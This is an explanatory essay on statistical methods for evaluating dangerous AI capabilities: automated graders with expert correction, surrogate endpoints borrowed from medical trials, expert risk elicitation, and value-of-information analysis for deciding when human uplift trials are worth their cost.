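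In a test on comparisons between two chatbots, choosing replies this way reached the usual precision with about 40 percent of the budget. But the costly "expert" was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap grader was a smaller model trained to imitate it. Human experts might be harder to predict. In another test, which used human grades of answers to questions, the method also saved money, but choosing replies this way worked little better than sampling them at random.

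Before experts have graded anything, a developer does not know where the automated grader makes mistakes. The researchers tried using the first 200 expert grades to find out, and also tried reusing a sampling plan from comparisons of other models. A poor reused plan makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the correction still comes from expert grades of the new model's replies.

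### Using several graders

Developers often have several automated graders to choose from. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating how many replies each grader should score within a fixed budget. For example, a cheap grader could score every reply, a better one could score some of them to correct the cheap grader's scores, and experts could grade a few to correct the better grader's scores. The method relies mainly on cheap graders when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows.

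In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) present a method that picks which automated graders to use for each item, then decides whether to ask an expert based on how uncertain those graders are likely to be. The gains varied with the graders' costs and errors. The researchers did not count the labels used to set up the method in the budget, so a developer starting without labels would have to pay for those too.

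Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that pooling repeated verdicts added little when the errors were correlated.

### Savings in real evaluations

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues measured how much expert work different automated metrics would save in machine translation. They wanted to know which of two systems was better, so the saving depended on how well a metric predicted the difference between the experts' scores for two translations of the same text. On average, it was about the square of that correlation. These are the savings for two of the six datasets:

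| Metric | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best metric (a version of MetricX) | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| COMET-20 | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| BLEU | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The metric that ranks systems most like people do doesn't always save the most expert work. COMET-20's rankings of the German translation systems matched human rankings best on a standard measure of agreement, but nine other metrics saved more work. Even a metric that tended to rank those systems backwards saved 0.8 percent of the expert work, because consistently wrong scores still contain information.

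Having experts grade both systems on the same texts, instead of different ones, often saved more grades than using any metric. It reduced the number of grades needed by 56 percent for German and 64 percent for Russian. The smallest reduction across all six datasets was about 14 percent.

The correction is still worthwhile, because uncorrected automated grades can be badly misleading. When Gao and colleagues used only a language model's grades, their 95 percent intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from expert grades alone.

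A rough calculation suggests that savings would also be small on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, where the automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time. If ties are rare and each side wins half the comparisons, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 and a saving of about 10 percent. Replacing the automated grader with a second expert, who would agree 71 percent of the time, would save only about 18 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from disagreement among the experts, which a better automated grader cannot remove.

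### Why the savings are limited for the best models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that an automated grader no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed. This limit holds however many replies it grades.

Suppose, for example, that an automated grader checks whether a model's replies are safe. Of 1,000 replies, 20 are dangerous, and the grader makes 20 mistakes. In the best case, it flags all 20 dangerous replies and 20 harmless ones, so half of its flags are false. The square of its correlation with the experts is then 0.49, which means that using it reduces the number of expert grades needed by just under half. The reduction would be smaller if some of the 20 mistakes were dangerous replies that the grader missed.

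A grader would have to agree with experts on more than 98 percent of replies to avoid the limit in this case. The required accuracy rises as models become safer, so a grader that saves a lot of work on a less safe model may save little on its successor. High agreement is not enough on its own, because much of it can be due to chance when dangerous replies are rare.

The proof assumes that grades are yes or no, that experts grade a random sample, and that the automated grade matches theirs at least half the time. It covers every unbiased method that uses no information about the replies beyond the two sets of grades. For graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference itself.

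Developers can save more when judging a task is much easier than doing it, or when they have enough data to train a specialised grader. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the value of each expert grade. Choosing which replies experts grade can also exceed the limit, as in the example where 100 grades were worth 276. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests on leading models, adding an automated grader to such a sampling plan rarely more than doubled the value of the expert grades.

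The savings in their main experiments were mostly below the limit, often well below it. The clearest exception was when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the correction rarely reduced the number of expert grades needed by more than a third (a factor of 1.5).

Without correction, a weak grader can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader gets right, plus some that the grader gets wrong. The best model will disagree with the grader most often and receive the lowest score.

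### What the correction cannot fix

Prediction-powered inference estimates the average grade that experts would give if they graded every reply. If the experts overlook a dangerous idea or overrate a plan that would fail in the laboratory, the corrected estimate will contain the same error, and narrowing its confidence interval will not make it a better measure of harm.

The method also doesn't reduce the number of participants a study needs. In a trial where people write plans with and without AI, an automated grader could reduce the number of plans that experts need to read. The developer would still have to recruit enough people to write the plans, because an automated grade can't show what someone who didn't take part would have achieved.

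If the developer changes the automated grader, the old correction no longer applies. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the grader can change the scores even when the replies stay the same. This is fairly easy to fix if the developer has kept the replies that experts graded. The new grader can score those replies, and the developer can calculate a new correction from the experts' existing grades.

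A new model requires new expert grades, because the grader's average error depends on the model. In the running example, the grader overstated the share of dangerous replies by 9.6 points on average. Suppose 10 percent of a new model's replies are dangerous. If the grader performed as well as before, it would flag 18 percent, and subtracting the old 9.6 points would give 8.4 percent. If the dangerous replies were subtler and the grader caught only half of them, it would flag 14 percent, and the same correction would give 4.4 percent, less than half the true rate.

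## Predicting trial results from automated scores

Experts can grade a sample of a new model's replies fairly quickly, but a human uplift trial takes months, so a developer usually has to decide about the model before anyone has run a trial on it. The developer then has to predict the trial's result from automated scores and trials of older models.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an immune marker, such as antibody levels in the blood, that predicts whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers can measure antibodies soon after vaccination instead of waiting to see who falls ill.

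In an AI trial, researchers would record how participants used the model, where it misled them and where it helped them past a difficulty. They would then find or write a test item for each of these and run the items on every new model. In the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, six of the ten people failed at their first attempt, five of them on the second of the three days, so items about that day's work would cover most of what went wrong. If differences between models' scores on such items matched differences in how much the models helped people, the items could replace a trial at roughly a tenth of the cost.

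Rodriguez and colleagues took a step in this direction when they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes from Active Site's trial. But a reader of SecureBio's post warned that this kind of analysis requires many assumptions. Researchers have to assume that the participant would have followed the better advice and then succeeded in the lab. They also can't replay a whole conversation, because the person would probably have asked different questions after getting a different reply.

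Tests made up only of questions an old model got wrong also make new models look better than they are. Suppose the old model had a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly. It would get about 30 of 100 logged questions wrong. If researchers asked it those 30 again, it would get about 21 right and seem to have improved, even though it hadn't changed. Researchers therefore need to rerun the old model alongside the new one, which they can't do if the company has withdrawn it.

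### How medicine validates a surrogate

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement they use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined it strictly, requiring that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome.

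Prentice turned this definition into two main conditions. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect. Among patients with the same surrogate measurements, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. In simplified notation, with *T* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, the second condition is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

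This is hard to satisfy. One of Prentice's examples is a breast cancer screening trial that counts advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

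A surrogate also works only for certain treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

For AI, the second condition would mean that any two models with the same test score give novices the same uplift. That would be false if one model handled vague questions better or gave more usable answers. Some participants in the Los Alamos pilot found that ChatGPT o1's long, detailed replies slowed them down, which an exam score would not reflect.

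A single trial can rarely establish that a surrogate meets Prentice's conditions, which *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* attributes mainly to a lack of statistical power. Trials of highly effective vaccines have a similar problem, because so few vaccinated people fall ill that it is hard to relate illness to antibodies. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the usual methods to such vaccines. Active Site's trial had too few successes, since only nine people completed the main workflow.

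*Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding any acceptable surrogate. Statisticians now often compare many trials instead. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then check how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. The surrogate doesn't have to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, as long as the relationship holds from trial to trial.

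### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and increased deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives by comparing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in 1,498 people whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

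Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a likely mechanism. The drugs also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. A dangerous rhythm can develop when this signal travels round a loop of heart tissue and keeps setting it off again. Tissue that has just fired needs time to recover, so the signal can keep circling only if the loop is longer than

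speed of the signal × recovery time.

If a drug halves the speed and the recovery time stays the same, a loop half as long is enough to sustain the rhythm. The drugs may therefore have removed many of the beats that can start such a rhythm while making it easier for the rhythm to continue once it started.

A poor blood supply to the heart may have made this worse. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide caused dangerous rhythms in dogs whose hearts had just lost part of their blood supply, at about one-twentieth of the concentration that caused them in dogs with healed heart attacks. A patient could therefore have done well on the drug at a check-up and died later, when the blood supply failed.

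A later trial, SWORD, tested d-sotalol, which lengthens the recovery time and so should make circling signals less likely. More people died on this drug too (5.0 percent, versus 3.1 percent on placebo), perhaps because a long recovery time can cause a different dangerous rhythm.

Extra heartbeats predicted which patients would die, but suppressing them did not prevent deaths. Similarly, participants who get correct answers from an AI may succeed more often, but a model with a higher score won't necessarily produce more successes. For example, it might also be more convincing when wrong, so novices check its advice less.

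People can also generalize too far from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### An invented example with five trials

Suppose that researchers have run the same trial on five models. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Test score | Uplift in the trial (percentage points) |
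|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 7 |
| D | 60 | 10 |
| E | 70 | 9 |

The correlation between score and uplift is 0.78, and the line that fits best is

uplift = 0.2 × score − 4.

A sixth model scores 80, so the line predicts an uplift of 12 points. The 95 percent interval for the result of a trial on this model is

12 ± 3.18 × 2.94 × √(1 + 1/5 + (80 − 50)²/1000) = 12 ± 13.6.

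The 2.94 measures how far the five results typically fall from the line. The 3.18 would be 1.96 if there were hundreds of trials, but it is larger here because five results give only a rough estimate of that scatter. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for scatter in the new result, the 1/5 for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The 50 is the average of the five scores, and the 1,000 is the sum of their squared distances from it.

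The interval runs from −1.6 to 25.6 points, so the developer can't tell whether the model gives no uplift or helps an extra quarter of novices succeed. The margin would fall from 13.6 to 10.3 points if the sixth model scored 50, in the middle of the earlier scores. But new models tend to score higher than old ones, so developers will usually have to predict beyond the range of earlier scores.

Part of the interval's width comes from chance variation in the sixth trial, which is separate from the true uplift the developer wants to know. Even if all the scatter around the line were due to chance, the interval for the true uplift would run from about 2 to 22 points. Running the sixth trial with 250 people per group would give a margin of error of about 5.7 points if roughly 12 percent of people succeeded. Predicting the trial's result to within 7 points would take about 20 earlier trials with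 the same spread of scores and the same scatter.

These calculations also assume that the relationship is a straight line and holds beyond the range of the earlier scores. If the test is no longer valid for the newest models, the true uplift could easily fall outside the interval.

### Why real trials would make the prediction less certain

Real trials differ in much more than the model they test. Active Site counted how many novices completed laboratory tasks, whereas Amazon's specialists graded written plans. A gain of 10 percent of the grading scale is not equivalent to 10 more people in every 100 completing a laboratory task, so researchers can't simply plot both results on one graph.

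Even if they could, differences in tasks and participants would add to the scatter. Suppose such differences shift each trial's result up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. The typical distance from the line would grow from 2.94 to about

√(2.94² + 5²) = 5.8,

and the interval for the sixth model would run from about −15 to 39 points.

Differences between trials are a bigger problem when they follow a pattern than when they are random. If trials of newer models used tasks where AI helps more, a line fitted to uplift against automated scores would be too steep, because some of the extra uplift would come from the tasks rather than the higher scores. Further trials with the same pattern would narrow the interval around the prediction without correcting the error.

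A single trial of several downloadable models would avoid most of these differences. Testing five models against a shared control group, with 250 people per group, would require 1,500 people, and the results would still apply only to the tasks tested. One of SecureBio's readers suggests a cheaper study, in which people with and without AI write a laboratory protocol and a trusted practitioner tries it out. Researchers could repeat this study more often to add points to the graph, but it would not measure whether participants could carry out the protocols they wrote.

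### Asking experts how much a score matters

There are too few trials to measure the link between scores and risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI test results would change that chance.

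The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts' estimates are somewhat inconsistent. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which is lower than their estimate if a model scored well on an exam. Enabling people to make a virus should be much stronger evidence of danger than an exam score. Perhaps the experts assumed that a model with a high score would also be better at everything else.

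Experts also did not seem to raise their estimates once a model had reached the score. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median risk estimate was again 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so comparing them is only a rough check.

Any link between a score and harm also depends on safeguards. The experts lowered their estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 percent for a scenario in which AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. After such a change, a developer would have to revise its conversion from score to risk.

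### From hacking puzzles to cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, asked about one step of an attack instead of the final harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

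The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these five. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest one their AI could solve. They estimated 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

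Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. On the fourth puzzle, members of one group settled on 55 to 60 percent and members of the other on 33 percent. The first group thought AI could supply technical skills that many criminals lack. The second thought success at puzzles would make little difference, because puzzles are isolated problems and real malware development involves many connected ones. Better Cybench scores would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what the scores mean. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift studies.

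The study was small. Only seven experts answered for every puzzle, and the researchers excluded two people who had misread the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the yearly damage as

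number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Nine experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one kind of attack. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other kinds. In seven of the nine cases, the calculated damage was higher with the AI available at the time than without it.

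The human experts' estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about very capable AI, and predicted less total damage. Their lower uncertainty may reflect overconfidence rather than greater accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by about a factor of four. If the errors all go in the same direction, for example because easier attacks attract more attackers, it could be wrong by a factor of 16.

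Critics of this approach would rather ask experts for the total damage directly, so that the experts can allow for things that simple multiplication leaves out, such as defenders responding to a wave of attacks. SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that people asked about total damage may each have a different scenario in mind. Narrow questions also make it easier to see where experts disagree, as they did with the Cybench groups. Researchers could ask both kinds of question and investigate any large difference between the answers.

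### Checking experts against trials

A more basic objection is that experts may be bad at predicting what people will achieve with AI. Most of the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues overestimated Active Site's novices.

After learning that only about 5 percent of the AI group had succeeded, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent would succeed in a 2026 repeat with newer models and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6 and 7.5 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Even if the true rate were 7 percent, chance could easily put the result for a group of 77 people anywhere from 1 to 13 percent. The forecasters may also have relied too heavily on the low result they had just seen when predicting what much better models would do.

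Researchers can use trials to check experts' forecasts as well as automated tests. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who had best predicted Active Site's results. After learning those results, this group put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.10 percent, half the median for all forecasters who answered again. One trial cannot show whether the 15 are better forecasters or were lucky, but if they also predicted the next few trials well, a developer would have good reason to give their estimates more weight.

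## When a costly human study is worth its price

A well-designed human study can still waste money if the developer would make the same decision whatever the result. Value-of-information analysis measures this by comparing the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after the study. If no possible result would change the decision, the two are equal and the study is worth nothing. Anthropic already reasons this way informally when it omits uplift trials that are unlikely to change its assessment.

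### An invented decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model gives novices dangerous uplift. Safeguards would cost 10, in any unit of money, and would prevent the harm completely. Without them, a dangerous model would cause harm worth 100. Releasing the model without safeguards therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer should pay 10 for the safeguards.

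If the developer could first learn whether the model was dangerous, it would pay for safeguards only when they were needed, at an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The value of perfect information is therefore 10 − 2 = 8. No study of this question can be worth more, so the developer can reject any study that costs more than 8, however accurate it is.

In general, with *C* for cost, E for an average over what might be true, and "min" for choosing the cheapest action,

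value of perfect information = min E(*C*) − E(min *C*)

value of an imperfect study = min E(*C*) − E(min E(*C* | result)).

Consider a trial that detects 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. It gives a positive result 24 percent of the time, and the developer then keeps the safeguards. After a negative result, the chance of danger falls to 0.04/0.76, or 5.3 percent. Unguarded release now has an expected cost of 5.3, which is less than the cost of safeguards. The average cost with the trial is

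0.24 × 10 + 0.76 × 5.26 = 6.4,

so the trial is worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6.

An automated proxy that detects 70 percent of dangerous models and clears 60 percent of safe ones is worth nothing by itself, because its result doesn't change the developer's decision. Even after a negative result, the chance of danger is 11.1 percent and the expected harm is 11.1, so the developer keeps the safeguards.

The same proxy becomes useful if the developer runs it first to decide whether to pay for the trial. These figures assume that the proxy and the trial make independent errors:

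| Proxy result | How often | Chance of danger | Value of then running the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 54% | 11.1% | 6.0 |
| Positive | 46% | 30.4% | 0.8 |

If the trial costs 4, the developer should not run it on every model, because it is worth only 3.6 on average. After a negative proxy result, however, the trial is worth 6, a net gain of 2. Negative results occur in 54 percent of cases, so running the trial only then gains about 1.1 on average. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to about 1.1 for the proxy, even though it would be worthless without the trial.

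It makes sense to run the trial after the reassuring score because this developer would otherwise pay for safeguards, so only more reassurance can change its decision. If it had started with a 5 percent chance of danger, it would have planned to release the model unguarded. The trial would then be worth 5.2 after a positive proxy result and 0.9 after a negative one. OpenAI considers a deep dive when automated scores cross a threshold, which suits this second situation. Among models that a developer already guards as a precaution, the best candidates for a trial may be those with the least alarming scores.

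### What waiting costs

A trial that takes half of the model's service life loses half its value if costs build up evenly and the developer keeps the safeguards on while it waits. The developer can then save money only in the second half, so the trial is worth 1.8 instead of 3.6.

Waiting without safeguards would be much worse, with an expected cost of 10 in the first half (half of 20) and 3.2 in the second (half of 6.4), or 13.2 in total. Keeping the safeguards on throughout and never running the trial would cost 10. Postponing a precaution to get information can therefore leave a developer worse off, even though free information can't do so by itself if the developer uses it sensibly.

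Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, built this effect into a method for comparing chemical tests. They define a test's net benefit as

value if the result were immediate − cost of delay − price of the test.

One analysis compared two invented tests of a chemical's potency. The fast test took a year, cost $5,000 and narrowed the potency to a 10,000-fold range. The slow one took five years, cost $5 million and narrowed it to a 100-fold range. For a fatal effect about which little was known, the slow test would have been worth more if both results had been immediate ($36.7 billion, against $31.4 billion). After subtracting the cost of delay, the fast test was worth more ($28.9 billion, against $23.1 billion).

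The result depended on how much people already knew. The slow test had the greater net benefit when preliminary information had narrowed the range of possible potencies, because the fast test was too imprecise to add much.

### Five days or two years

EPA used this framework to compare ETAP, its five-day rat test, with the traditional two-year rodent study. The traditional study and the official assessment that follows it take about eight years in total.

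*The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024) gives the results for 360 scenarios. EPA varied how many people were exposed to a chemical and how heavily, how much illness and regulation would cost, and how long each route would take. It estimated exposure from data on 1,578 chemicals and set the yearly cost of harm at $1,000, $10,000 or $110,000 per affected person.

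The scenarios covered two idealised regulators. One restricts a chemical when the health benefits exceed the cost of the restrictions. The other ignores that cost and acts once it is confident that the risk exceeds a target, usually one in a million. If the evidence is too uncertain to place the risk above or below the target, the second regulator needs a test before it can decide.

These are the results, in billions of dollars, for the cost-weighing regulator in one of the nine basic scenarios, with medium exposure. The first row is calculated from the other two.

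| | Five-day test | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result were immediate | 112 | 143 |
| Cost of delay | 11 | 169 |
| Net benefit | 101 | −26 |

Testing costs too little to show up in these figures. The two-year study gives better information, but the harm people suffer while the regulator waits outweighs that benefit. In a simpler example from Harrill, 100,000 people each suffer $10,000 of harm a year. Ending their exposure after two years instead of five prevents $3 billion of harm.

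For the regulator that weighed costs, the five-day test was the better choice in 82 percent of scenarios, and not testing was better in the rest. For the other regulator, testing was unnecessary in about 7 percent of scenarios. Of the rest, the five-day test had the greater net benefit in 89 percent and the greater return per dollar in 99 percent.

The exceptions fit the reasoning in the invented case. At the highest exposures, the cost-weighing regulator did best by restricting the chemical at once, because waiting even a few months cost more than the information was worth. At the lowest exposures, delay did little harm, and the two-year study had a greater net benefit than the five-day test for the regulator with a risk target. In one such scenario, the study was worth $3.2 billion and the test was worth $0.8 billion.

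### Why the faster test usually won

EPA counted costs and benefits over 20 years in its basic scenarios and allowed two years to put a restriction into effect. If the study and assessment took eight years, ten of those 20 years would pass before anyone was protected.

The faster test was also only a little less accurate. In EPA's draft analysis, *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), the five-day test reduced the initial uncertainty about a chemical's potency by 56 percent, compared with 66 percent for the two-year study. The later version assumed more uncertainty for the five-day test, but it was still the better choice in most comparisons. About three quarters of the two-year study's uncertainty, measured as variance, came from differences between rodents and people, and a longer rat study can't reduce that part. Similarly, recruiting more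 students for an AI trial would not show how attackers differ from students.

A third reason applies less well to AI. EPA assumed that people would remain exposed to a chemical until the test was finished, so every year of delay did harm. An AI developer can keep safeguards on or postpone a release while it waits, and then the main harm from delay is that people get less use from the model. EPA's result is most relevant to models that are already available without safeguards.

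### Objections and cheaper alternatives

In the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* (2023), outside reviewers supported the method and agreed that the faster test was the better choice under EPA's assumptions. But they pointed out that EPA had assumed a chemical with no earlier data, while most chemicals have some. This matters because earlier data favoured the slow test in one of the comparisons by Hagiwara and colleagues.

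The reviewers also wanted more justification for the eight years. Only four of those years were for the study, and the other four were for the assessment, which EPA could shorten without changing the study. They suggested comparing the five-day test with a two-year study followed by a similarly streamlined assessment, or with a 90-day study. In the later version, EPA also tried durations of six and 14 years.

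The reviewers also criticized EPA for taking the cost of restrictions from air pollution rules, although the tests concerned chemicals that people swallow. They objected that EPA gave no value to knowing which disease a chemical causes, which the five-day test doesn't identify. They warned against using the results to abandon the two-year study in other situations.

Simon, Ryman and Becker (2024), in *Value of information case study*, then applied EPA's framework to an even cheaper option, doing no new test and using a generic safe limit for chemicals with little data. They found that this default protected health at least as well as either test, and that it had a lower cost of delay and a higher return on investment in all nine basic exposure scenarios. Ryman and Becker work for the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, and Becker was on the panel that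 reviewed EPA's draft. Chemical companies could save money if regulators required fewer tests, so an independent group should repeat the comparison. But the result is plausible, since a default is available immediately and EPA's analysis showed how expensive delay can be.

The equivalent default for AI would be to require safeguards on every model above some general level of ability. A trial is worth paying for only if it leads to better decisions than that rule would. In the invented case it does, because it lets the developer remove safeguards from some safe models.

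As early as 1988, Lave and colleagues compared lifetime rodent studies with no testing and found that, for most chemicals, a study was not worth its cost. According to Hagiwara and colleagues, the method sorted chemicals by whether they cause cancer in people and whether the rodent study was positive, much as the invented case sorts AI models.

*Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) adds that the best screening test does not have to be the most accurate or the cheapest. In the invented case, a shorter trial might detect 80 percent of dangerous models and clear 80 percent of safe ones, which would make it worth 2.8. If the shorter trial cost 1 and the full trial cost 3, their net benefits would be 1.8 and 0.6, respectively.

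### When people disagree about the danger

EPA could base its starting estimates on toxicity data for hundreds of chemicals, but AI developers have only a few trials and a wide range of opinions. The value of a trial depends heavily on which opinion they start from. In the invented case, with *p* for the initial chance of danger, the trial is worth

73*p* − 1 if *p* is below 10 percent, and 9 − 27*p* if it is above,

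or nothing when the formula gives a negative number. Its value is highest, at 6.3, when *p* is exactly 10 percent, because the developer is then undecided about safeguards. It is worth something only if *p* is between about 1.4 and 33 percent.

A sceptic who puts the chance at 1 percent and a worried expert who puts it at 40 percent would therefore both consider the trial worthless. The sceptic would release the model unguarded even after a positive result, and the worried expert would keep the safeguards even after a negative one. But someone who gave their views equal weight would start at 20.5 percent and value the trial at about 3.5. So disagreement can be a good reason to run a trial, provided the decision-maker is open to both views. Before paying for it, the developer could ask each side what result would change its mind. If neither side can name one, the developer probably needs a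 more accurate study.

### When the possible loss is extreme

If unguarded harm costs 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should keep the safeguards unless the chance of danger is below 1 percent. A negative result from the original trial only lowers that chance to 5.3 percent, so the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result. The trial is therefore worth nothing, although perfect information is still worth 8. A trial that clears 90 percent of safe models would have to detect more than 96 percent of dangerous ones to be useful.

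By the earlier formula for trial size, a trial with nearly three times as many people could detect 99 percent of dangerous models and would be worth 5.2. Extreme losses can therefore make a small trial worthless and a large one worth paying for. But if 5 percent of dangerous models help only people unlike the volunteers, adding volunteers would not raise the detection rate above 95 percent.

Nobody knows how much an AI-enabled catastrophe would cost, so a method that doesn't require that figure is appealing. Price and colleagues compare chemical tests by their cost per correct decision, counting each year in which a regulator has the right answer. In their examples, making a test five times as fast or cutting its cost to a fifth could matter more than making it five times as precise. Precision mattered about as much as speed and cost when regulators had to distinguish small differences in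 risk.

For AI, however, this method would leave out the most important difference between errors, because it treats a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm. If the model in the invented case will be in use for 24 months and the trial takes 12, the proxy provides 14.9 months of correct answers on average, because it is right 62 percent of the time and answers immediately. The trial is right 88 percent of the time but covers only the last 12 months, so it provides 10.6. By this method the proxy looks better, even though it would not change the developer's decision.

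### Who should pay for a trial

A trial may be worth its price to several developers together even if no one developer would pay for it. For example, a trial that costs 5 is too expensive for a developer who values it at 3.6. If three such developers have similar models and would all act on the result, the trial is worth 10.8 to them together, but each may still prefer to wait for another to pay.

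A trial can also help with decisions about later models. If researchers used what they learned in it to improve the proxy, so that it detected 80 percent of dangerous models and cleared 70 percent of safe ones, the proxy would be worth 2 for each new model. Over five similar decisions it would be worth 10, more than the trial was worth for the model it tested. These gains would shrink if the proxy became less valid as models improved.

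A company may also undervalue a trial because most of the harm would fall on other people. If it would bear only 5 of the 100 in harm, paying 10 for safeguards would never save it money, so even perfect information would be worth nothing to it. EPA avoided this problem by counting costs to all of society. Governments have reason to fund or require trials when a company's own losses would be much smaller than the public's.

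### When a reassuring result is misread

EPA gave no value to a test that only confirmed a decision the regulator would have made anyway. In the draft, EPA acknowledged that greater confidence in a chemical's safety could also be worth something, but said there was no agreed way to value it. Developers and the public may also want a trial for reassurance, but a weak trial can easily reassure them too much.

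Active Site's trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the invented case, a trial that detected 36 percent of dangerous models and had a 5 percent false-positive rate would usually find nothing significant. After such a result, the chance of danger would still be 14.4 percent, so the developer should keep the safeguards. Someone who read "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would remove them. The expected cost would then be

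0.112 × 10 + 0.128 × 100 = 13.9,

where 0.112 is the chance of a positive result and 0.128 the chance that the trial misses a dangerous model. Without the trial, the developer would have kept the safeguards at a cost of 10, so misreading the result makes the trial worth −3.9 before anyone has paid for it. The developer could guard against this by committing in advance to keep the safeguards after a null result. But the safeguards would then stay on whatever the trial found, so the developer would be better off saving its money for a larger one.
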